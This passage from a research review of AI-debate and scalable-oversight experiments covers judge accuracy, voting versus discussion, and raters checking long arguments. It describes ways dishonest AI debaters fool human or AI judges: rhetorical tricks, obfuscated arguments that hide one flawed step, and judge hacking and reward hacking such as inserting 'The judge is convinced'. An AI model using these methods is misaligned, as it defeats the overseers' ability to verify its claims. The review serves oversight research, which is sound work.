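| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among judges with mainstream views, at 15.2 points. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better, while debate helped both groups equally, by about seven points.

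Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. About half of these judges gave up their answer. Debate reduced this harm, at least among mainstream judges, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

Debate made judges seven percentage points more accurate than their own first answers, which is useful, but voting might have achieved nearly as much. Three judges who are each right 63.2% of the time and make independent errors would be right 69.3% of the time by majority vote, without any AI. A single judge was right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and each session took about 11 minutes. People with similar beliefs would probably make the same mistakes, which would make the vote less accurate, so it would be sensible to mix mainstream and sceptical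 judges. Rahman and colleagues did not compare debate with a vote. A company could combine debate with voting, and might also let several judges of a debate confer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people can recognise the truth without an opponent's help. In the conversations with AI it describes, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were not confident in their own answers. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. The truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was an AI rather than a person.

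These people heard one AI at a time, so the result is closer to a finding about consultancy than about debate. It doesn't show whether an opponent could have exposed the false claims. But it suggests that judges will do little to expose false claims on unfamiliar questions, so the opponent will have to expose most of them.

### Training systems to debate

Khan, Kenton and Elasky got all their results by instructing models to debate. The original proposal was instead to train models by rewarding the winner, which could make them more honest or better at fooling the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* points to the first outcome because, as its title indicates, judges became more accurate when models learned to win debates against copies of themselves.

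*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a current training method in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. The model in training may then learn to score well without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. In the debate version, Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, Alice replies, and the judge gives a verdict. The main finding, as given in the title, is that this training reduces reward hacking.

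This matters more for AI safety than another gain in judging finished answers, because reward hacking is the problem a better training signal should solve. It also means that the replies may be useful in training. Elasky and colleagues could not have detected this because they did not train their models, and they left the question open. Still, the judge in RLAIF is an AI, and training against a human judge would reward whatever persuades people.

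### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) investigated how far style alone can sway human judges. AI systems wrote debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had suspected most. Both sides had to stick to facts from the story. Each of 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and chose the side they thought was right.

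In most of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical trick. That side repeatedly referred back to its opening account, padded its argument with extra detail, used professional-sounding jargon, or relied on a logical fallacy. For example, it might call a suspect's explanation dishonest and then cite that dishonesty as proof that he meant to mislead the police. The researchers assigned the trick to the side accusing the culprit in half of these debates and to the other side in the rest.

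On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). According to the researchers' statistical model, participants chose the side that spoke first 69% of the time when it used a trick and 52% of the time when its opponent did. The 8.6 points are half that gap. Each of the four tricks seemed to help, by 7 to 11 points, but none of these individual effects was statistically significant.

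The tricks shifted participants towards the side that used them, but they supported the true answer as often as the false one, and their effects on overall accuracy cancelled out. The published results imply that participants were right about 51% of the time in debates without tricks and about 52% of the time in debates with them. If equal numbers of participants read each kind of manipulated debate, accuracy was about 60% when the side accusing the culprit used the trick and 43% when the other side did.

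Manipulation would therefore make judges less accurate if dishonest debaters used it more often or more effectively than honest ones. Liu and colleagues told their AI systems which tricks to use, so the experiment does not show whether a system trained to win would discover them, or which side would benefit more. They also did not test debates in which both sides used tricks, which might be the usual result if training rewarded trickery.

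The opponents in these debates also had no chance to object. To isolate the effect of each trick, the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches. An opponent who had seen the new version could have told the judge that the argument was circular or the jargon empty. Irving and colleagues were relying on that kind of reply. The experiment shows that judges do not reliably discount bad rhetoric on their own, but it did not test whether they would still fall for it after someone had pointed it out.

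Liu and colleagues also tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Because they selected for tricks that worked, the average rhetorical trick may have an effect smaller than 8.6 points. But training could select for effective tricks in a similar way, by rewarding whatever sways the judge.

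Without any tricks, the judges were right about 51% of the time, which is close to chance and a worse result for debate than the shift itself. Some of this must be because the wrong suspect chosen had already fooled many readers. The judges also had no verified quotations, unlike those who reached 84% and 88% accuracy on the science-fiction stories. In this experiment, the judges' confidence was no guide to accuracy, because those who felt surest were right less than half the time.

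Participants were more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63% against 41%), which Liu and colleagues attribute to a first-speaker advantage. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second may have been harder. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 29% and 51% on those stories, and 72% and 66% on the other two. In the ICML trial, which randomised the order separately for each paper, speaking first had no detectable advantage.

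Warning judges about manipulation may not make them more accurate. Only 30% of the participants who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used a trick. These participants chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). The tricks were as likely to accompany a true accusation as a false one, so judges who distrusted the side using them rejected good cases along with bad ones.

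## Groups of judges who discuss an AI debate

Judges who read the same AI debate could compare notes before giving their verdicts and tell each other when one of them has missed an objection or fallen for jargon. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, citing AISI's research agenda among the works that suggest using more than one judge. Reading the debate made people more accurate, but discussing it afterwards had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

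### Debates about unfamiliar science

The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false alternative is that the government supported research into such flights but changed its priorities after deciding they were not viable.

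Participants first answered a general question, such as whether humans have ever developed supersonic aircraft. Those who answered no were more likely to choose the false statement about the ban. This let the researchers track judges who started with a true general belief separately from those who started with a false one. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each writing up to 100 words per round, and chose again.

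In the discussion condition, participants then joined a text chat in groups of two to four. One of the researchers posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to contribute and closed the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. Group members did not have to agree, and each gave a final verdict in private.

In this experiment the AI's advantage was that it knew more about the subject, whereas in the science-fiction experiments it had a document that the judges could not read. But the judges had no verified quotations, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. In the debate about the ban, one copy of Claude wrote that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only the two copies' conflicting claims to go on, and so did her group unless somebody in it remembered the aircraft.

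The researchers took the true statements from specialised sources such as NASA, but no experts in the ten subjects checked them. One general statement they treated as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ. Any mistakes in the answer key would distort measured accuracy, though they would probably affect verdicts before and after discussion in much the same way.

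### What discussion added

The discussion condition had 127 participants. The table shows how many of them chose the true specific statement at each stage.

| Judge's general belief at the start | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (77 people) | 66.2% | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| False (50 people) | 30.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| All | 51.97% | 62.99% | 62.20% |

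After reading the debate, 21 people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. After the discussion, six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one.

Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.118 for the debate and p = 1.0 for the discussion). But there is more evidence for the debate than for the discussion, because two other groups had followed the same steps through the end of the debate. In one, which stopped there, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the other, it rose by only 3.8 points. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 5 to 16 points, which includes the seven-point gain that Rahman and colleagues found for claims about COVID-19. A separate group who heard a single AI consultant became slightly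 less accurate (51.3% to 48.8%).

The estimate for discussion is less precise. If each person is counted as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about five. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because people in the same chat influence each other and may all switch in the same direction. Only 13 people changed their answers. For the gain to be statistically significant, even without a correction for multiple tests, at least 11 of them would have had to switch to the right answer, an improvement of seven points. Burdea and Woon's students gained between 4 and 11 points individually when they could chat, and an effect at the lower end of that range could easily have gone undetected here.

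The average may also hide an effect in the groups that needed discussion most. If three people are each right 63% of the time and judge independently, all three will agree in about 30% of groups, and those groups have little to discuss. Carro and colleagues do not report separate results for groups whose members disagreed.

Still, there are reasons to expect little from discussion in this setting. The members of a group had all read the same few hundred words, so most of what they could tell each other was already in the debate. The debate also contained a case for each side, probably better than the judges could have made themselves. A judge could add something new only if she knew about the subject, and the others would have had to take her word for it, whereas on the logic puzzles one person could supply a missing argument that the others could check for themselves.

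Discussion raised people's average confidence from 65.8 to 71.1 but did not improve their accuracy. Carro and colleagues compare this with consultancy, after which people were also more confident but no more accurate.

If discussion raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, a company that trusts only verdicts above a confidence threshold will accept more wrong ones. Before any discussion, confidence was a useful guide. Among people who had read a debate, verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. The researchers do not report whether confidence after discussion still separated right answers from wrong ones.

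### Discussion with two AI models

In another condition, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers assigned each model one of the two statements to defend and did not tell participants what kind of partners they had. Accuracy was 50.48% at the start, 54.29% after the debate and 57.14% after the discussion. Neither increase was statistically significant (both p = 1.0).

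During the discussion, nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one. The results are compatible with a loss of about four points or a gain of about ten, so they do not show that AI partners are better or worse than human ones. The models took opposite sides, so the discussion was more like a second debate that the judge could join than a conversation among colleagues trying to find the answer.

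The models' own verdicts became less accurate during the discussion. The researchers had instructed one model in each group to start with the true general belief and the other to start with the false one. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 88.4% among models with the true belief and from 32.6% to 24.4% among those with the false belief. An AI partner in such a group may therefore contribute arguments without judging them reliably.

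### Whether voting did better

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains of any method with several judges.

| Method | What the percentages count | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 51.97% | 62.99% | 62.20% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.48% | 54.29% | 57.14% |
| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.06% | 62.50% | No discussion |
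| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.83% | 65.28% | No discussion |

Both voting gains are 19.4 points and statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the votes were simulated. The researchers sorted 216 people who had read a debate, some of whom later discussed it, into artificial groups of three who had read the same one. They then calculated each group's majority verdict from the verdicts its members gave before any discussion.

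The gain of 19.4 points shows how much the debate improved the votes, not how much voting improved on single judges. Among the same 216 people, 43 switched to the right answer after the debate and 15 to the wrong one, a gain of 13.0 points for individuals. Most of the remaining difference comes from the arithmetic of majority voting. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *v* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is close to one half, a small change in *p* changes *v* by about one and a half times as much. A gain of 13.0 points for individuals should therefore become a gain of about 19.5 points for votes, almost exactly the 19.4 observed.

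The same formula explains why the votes started so low. The paper doesn't report how accurate the 216 people were individually, but if independent judges were each right 45.4% of the time, their vote would be right 43.1% of the time, as it was before the debate. For the vote to be right 62.5% of the time, as it was afterwards, each judge would have to be right 58.4% of the time. The difference in individual accuracy is again 13 points. On this estimate, the vote was about two points less accurate than a single judge before the debate, when most verdicts were wrong, and about four points more accurate after it.

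People in the discussion condition happened to do better than the rest of the pool. They were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after discussing it, almost the same as the majority vote, which was right in 45 of 72 groups (62.5%). The confidence-weighted vote was right in only two more groups (65.3%). With 72 groups, the 95% confidence interval for the majority vote alone runs from about 51% to 74%.

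A fair test would compare each discussion group's majority answer before and after its members talked, with a rule for ties in groups of two or four. The paper does not report this comparison. If people in the discussion condition had voted in threes straight after the debate, and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 69% of the time. The same calculation for their answers after discussion gives 68%, but the figure would fall towards 62% if talking had made group members more likely to share mistakes. Only one person in ten changed their answer, so the loss in majority accuracy was probably small.

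The evidence therefore does not establish that voting is more accurate than discussion. But it gives a company little reason to pay for discussion, because each chat took up to ten minutes of several people's time, plus a coordinator's, and produced no visible improvement.

The accuracy of voting also depended heavily on who was in the group. The researchers gave half of the 72 groups a majority who started with the true general belief, and the other half a majority who started with the false one. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 83.3% of the groups with a mostly true starting belief and 41.7% of the groups with a mostly false one. At those rates, if three quarters of a company's panels had mostly false beliefs about a subject, its votes would be right only about 52% of the time. For subjects that most people misunderstand, the company would do better to look for raters who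 do not share the misunderstanding than to add more raters who do.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, which let them compare many more panels. When models judged alone, debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite statistically significant. Because the models could already answer many of the questions correctly, the researchers instructed some judges to hold true general beliefs and others to hold false ones. They then formed panels in which one group or the other had a majority of one.

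When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged as a panel, requiring consensus reduced the share of right decisions from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Part of this decline may have occurred because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and 24 lost a right answer during discussion, so many of those 24 may have ended in deadlock instead of choosing the wrong statement.

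Majority votes by similar panels were right 53.8% of the time, almost ten percentage points more than decisions by panels forced to reach consensus. But the two results came from separate runs, and about half of the gap existed before discussion began.

The clearest pattern in these panels was that judges conformed to the majority. When the judges did not have to agree, those in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When they had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges who were right gave up the right answer somewhat more often than those who were wrong adopted it. The researchers take this as a sign that wrong positions may be more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

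Discussion helped when the panels were more varied. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, individual accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion (p = 0.006). Accuracy had fallen from 61.3% to 58.3% while the judges read the debate, so about half of the gain made up for that loss. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly during discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also found gains from discussion among models made by three companies.

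The researchers also gave the varied panels different demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the profiles caused the difference in results. They did not test voting without discussion in varied panels, which might have worked just as well.

These results may not apply to people. A person with a false belief about supersonic aircraft has usually never learned the truth, whereas the AI judges probably knew it and were following an instruction to believe otherwise. The researchers had also told the models to revise that belief if the arguments were strong enough, so some changes of mind may reflect how each model handled the conflicting instructions. The assigned beliefs were also much stronger than people's beliefs. In the groups that mixed people and AI models, the gap in accuracy between judges with true beliefs and those with false ones was over 60 points for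 the models and about 30 for the people.

People also differ more from each other than copies of one model do, so human groups should resemble the varied AI panels more than the identical ones. But the human groups in this study did not gain from discussion.

### Juries and judge hacking

Real AI systems may be more dangerous than these debaters because training could teach them what their judges tend to get wrong. Researchers call this judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, a model trained with an AI judge and no opponent learned to use impersonation and to add comments such as "The judge is convinced".

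Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as reported by Carro and colleagues, argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. With a diverse jury, a trick that works on one juror would also have to work on others who do not share her weakness.

Suppose each juror has a blind spot covering 20% of claims and can be talked into a wrong verdict on any of them. If three jurors have the same blind spot, a dishonest debater can win a majority vote on all of those claims. If their blind spots are independent, the debater can win a majority on only 10.4% of claims, or 5.8% with five such jurors.

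Random claims would then fool the jury less often, but a trained debater might not argue for random claims. If it can choose which false answer to defend, it can look for one that most jurors would fail to recognise as false, and it needs only one. Carro and colleagues assigned the statements that debaters defended in their study, so the debaters could not search for such claims. The researchers acknowledge that their results concern average performance and do not show how a jury would cope with an opponent that seeks out its weaknesses.

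Another approach is to design the debate to tolerate some human error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on no more than a certain fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One AI tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and another tries to refute it. The second AI may tamper with some of the human answers the debate relies on, so the first should have to make a case that does not depend on a few possibly mistaken answers. A diverse jury could make this easier by reducing the fraction of wrong answers, if its members do not share the same blind spots.

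Improving the debate may also make up for a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers weakened the AI judge and then let the first debater reply to its critic. Accuracy came close to what the stronger judge had achieved without the reply.

Discussion could undermine the protection that a diverse jury offers. A juror who has fallen for a misleading argument may repeat it to the others in her own words, and they may trust her more than they trusted the AI. But another juror might spot the trick and explain it to her. Researchers could test which happens more often by training a debater to persuade one set of judges, then showing its arguments to new juries and comparing their votes with and without discussion.

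## Arguments that no rater in the group can check

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments from 2020 in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who could reason well but knew little physics. A debater with the wrong answer could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that nobody could find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but not which step had failed, so the judge could not tell the argument from a sound one. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no solution to it.

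They did solve a different problem, ambiguity. A dishonest debater might say early on that "the force on the ball increases", and later claim to have meant either the total force or only the pull of the string, whichever suited him. They addressed this with cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the company saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it cannot tailor its answer. A dishonest debater must settle the details in advance or risk contradicting himself. Nobody can copy a human debater, so one version of the experiment used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

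Cross-examination does not expose an obfuscated argument, because a debater can be clear and consistent about every step without knowing which one is false.

### How to hide a flaw from everyone

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater picks a value *X* and argues that the number has no factors below *X* and none above it, so it must be prime. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors lie, and finding them can be far too hard for any computer. He can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

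Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. But they also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a related claim A that has an even chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these two statements is false, whether or not A is true. He splits each statement again so that a true statement always gives two true ones and a false statement gives one true and one false. After seven rounds he has 128 steps. Only one is false, so any given step is more than 99% likely to be true.

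A judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones. Some of the honest physics arguments had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a narrow point. An expert may also know the answer from long experience and have no short chain of reasoning that a layperson could follow.

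As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, though, so some of the arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed. Their experiments show that people can hide a flaw this way, but do not measure how often an AI would.

### Five raters and a hundred steps

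Adding raters helps only if they can check a large part of the argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and each of five raters has time to check ten. If they choose their steps at random, each has a 10% chance of checking the wrong step, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they divide the steps between them, they check 50 different steps, and the chance rises to 50%.

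Real raters will miss some mistakes, so the table also shows results for a rater who notices the mistake 70% of the time when looking at the step that contains it.

| Chance of finding the flaw | Raters choose steps at random | Raters divide the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every check is perfect | 41% | 50% |
| Raters notice 70% of mistakes | 30% | 35% |

Discussion can help the raters divide the work, but a company could do the same by sending each rater a list of steps to check. Dividing the work also helps less as arguments get longer. With 1,000 steps, the five raters would find the flaw 4.9% of the time by choosing steps at random and 5% of the time by dividing them up, even if they caught every mistake in the steps they checked.

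Raters also object to correct steps. If they do so 5% of the time, 50 checks will produce two or three false alarms on average, and an argument with no flaws will draw at least one objection 92% of the time. When the argument contains a flaw, only about one objection in eight will be about that flaw.

If another rater independently rechecks every step that draws an objection, and the group keeps the objection only if both agree, the average number of false alarms falls from about 2.5 to 0.12. The chance of finding the real flaw also falls, from 35% to 24.5%. The extra work is small, because only about three steps need rechecking. If the raters discuss a step instead of rechecking it independently, one may point out something the other has overlooked, which could save some of the real objections.

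All of this assumes that the raters know enough to recognise the mistake when they see it. If the wrong step depends on a fact about fluid dynamics that none of them has learned, they may have almost no chance of noticing it, and neither dividing the work nor discussing it will help much. Discussion can reveal a missing fact when someone in the group knows it, but here nobody does.

Some arguments are much safer to check by sampling. If an argument could fail only when ten of its 100 steps were wrong, five careful raters checking steps at random would find at least one mistake over 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments of this kind, or arguments short enough for them to search for a single flaw.

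### Judging one step at a time

Another drawback of dividing an argument between raters is that nobody sees the whole. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Its staff read Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote claims about them, roughly half of which were true. For each claim, one person wrote a supporting argument made of smaller claims and quotations from the review, and another chose quotations that might undermine it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step. The method, known as factored evaluation, accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely enough.

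| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method accepted few false claims, but it rejected most true ones. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. The results do not show whether splitting claims into smaller ones worked better than giving judges the quotations directly.

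The figures are also optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and generally leaned towards believing it. The rule that gave 69% accuracy nearly let any one judge reject a whole claim by strongly doubting one step. When Ought instead required the median judgement to be above 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. This suggests that a few judges noticed problems that most others missed, although Ought may also have picked a rule that fitted chance patterns in the sample of 49 arguments.

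One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The smaller claims supporting it were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its political message. Judges did not notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the smaller claims, and the person arguing against it could not explain this to them because the rules allowed only quotations.

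Ought suggests allowing explanations as well as quotations. Discussion might also have worked, since a judge who noticed the gap could have described it to the others, who could have checked it by rereading the claims. But Ought kept the judges apart to find out whether people who saw only one step could evaluate a long argument together. The experiment therefore shows how much judges differ, but not whether discussion would have helped.

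Its arguments also had only a few steps. About half of them supported claims their writers believed to be false, but a capable AI might make each step of a false argument look more plausible than these writers did.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

A debate could avoid obfuscation if the debaters wrote out every step in a form that people can judge, as in the earlier scheme by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

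*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the argument short by changing the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, which Alice splits in turn. A human judges only the narrow question at the end. Alice gains points if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if he was wrong in the other direction. The further Bob's estimate was from the truth, the more points she gains or loses.

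If neither side knows which of the argument's 100 steps is false, Bob loses 99% of the time in the original form of debate, because he has to pick out the false step. In the new form, he can say that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. If Alice replies that his probability for some step is too low, she gains 0.01 of a point in the 99% of cases where the step is true and loses 0.99 of a point in the other 1%. On average she gains nothing, so she has no reason to use an obfuscated argument.

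But a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are true, and an honest Alice then gains only 0.01 of a point by correcting him. The method therefore needs arguments that are less sensitive to errors in individual steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number, *ρ*. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*.

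For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false, as in the obfuscated argument. A conclusion based on many separate pieces of evidence is more stable. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so *ρ* is only 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with *d* levels of splitting:

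*an honest Alice's average score ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)*

*any Alice's average score against a good Bob ≤ (share of her answers that are right)/ρ^(d+1) + η*

The first result holds for most questions, however much computing power Bob has. In the second, the designers choose the small error *η*, and Bob needs more computing power to make it smaller. Together the results mean that Alice cannot match an honest debater's score unless nearly all of her answers are right. Bob does not need much more computing power than Alice, so he does not have to solve problems that are too hard for both of them.

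The guarantee holds only if Alice can find a stable argument and answer every smaller claim in it correctly, and the human is right about the final question. Training must also lead both systems to play nearly as well as they can, with Bob adapting to Alice's strategy. Alice must split each claim into only a few parts, because Bob's computing needs grow by a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten. Scores can also be tiny. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average score of only 1/256 of a point.

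The method rejects a true claim if it has no stable argument, so stability affects how many true claims are accepted. A good Bob can defeat false claims even without stability. The paper's title refers to avoiding obfuscation, but its abstract makes the weaker claim that the method mitigates the problem. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version. The work is mathematical, so experiments are still needed to find out whether AI systems learn to play this way and how many useful arguments are stable.

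If the method works, it would give raters much easier questions. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a dispute about a large change to a program narrows, claim by claim, to which version of a software library the live system uses. A rater can look that up without understanding the rest of the program, and can show the answer to any colleague who doubts it.

### How many checks a claim needs

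A single rater questioning a single AI may also be able to check a claim piece by piece. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out when this is reliable. The rater accepts a claim after enough checks pass and rejects it as soon as one fails. To know how far to trust the result, a company needs two figures for each check: the highest chance that a false claim would pass, whatever the AI says, and the highest chance that the rater would make a mistake in carrying it out.

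Their example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any clashes. If she picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, a faulty schedule will fail the check with probability at least 1/*J*. The AI cannot reduce this chance by arguing well, because it does not choose the requirement. The AI's explanation may help her decide what to check next, but it does not count as evidence.

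More checks catch more false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a false claim passes each check at most half the time, it will pass five in a row at most about 3% of the time. If the rater carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim will pass all five about 90% of the time, and both figures might be good enough.

The same approach fails for the argument with 100 steps. To have a 95% chance of finding its one flaw, raters would have to check 95 of the steps, even if they never missed a mistake. If they also objected to 5% of correct steps, a sound argument would pass all 95 checks less than 1% of the time. Sharing the checks among more people would reduce tiredness, but it would change this result only if it made each check more accurate.

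Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also show that several small checks can be reliable when one large check with the same total effort is not, provided that splitting the task makes each check easy enough to compensate for the smaller effort spent on it. They tested a related procedure with AI models in both roles. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Because no people took part, the simulations cannot show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

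### Answering what one knows and trusting the AI with the rest

People may simply accept a claim they cannot check, which can look like successful oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested that people may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the others.

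On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. Accuracy was highest among people who had sent none. A later experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories, where participants had no time to read the whole text and so rarely knew the answer. The pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, since people may also send more messages when a question is harder.

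This strategy can look better than it is. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the AI is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the AI's answer to the rest, she will be right on 40% + 0.6 × 75%, or 85%. She beats the AI by ten points without finding any flaw in its reasoning. The advantage disappears once the AI knows everything she knows.

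Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few people would know anything about. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's answer was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting all of the model's answers. Half of them had also read arguments by the model for both options. This group reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the difference in improvement between the groups was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong.

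*Confirmation bias* examines 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. People can therefore find some mistakes in subjects they do not know, but a more consistent model would give them fewer contradictions to notice.

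In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, learned that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it.

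The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One participant who understood little of a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The lists of suggested research questions did little to help people find contrary evidence. Where the AI's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a beginner towards the right one.

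Another ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers make good researchers less accurate. The scores of people who saw the answers varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, compared with 12 for the ten who didn't, as one would expect if many of them were following the same source.

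Accepting the same AI's answers can make a panel less accurate even when it raises each member's individual score. If three people without AI help are each right 73% of the time and make independent errors, their majority will be right 82% of the time. If all three accept the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time, their majority will also be right 75% of the time.

### Which kinds of AI help people trust too much

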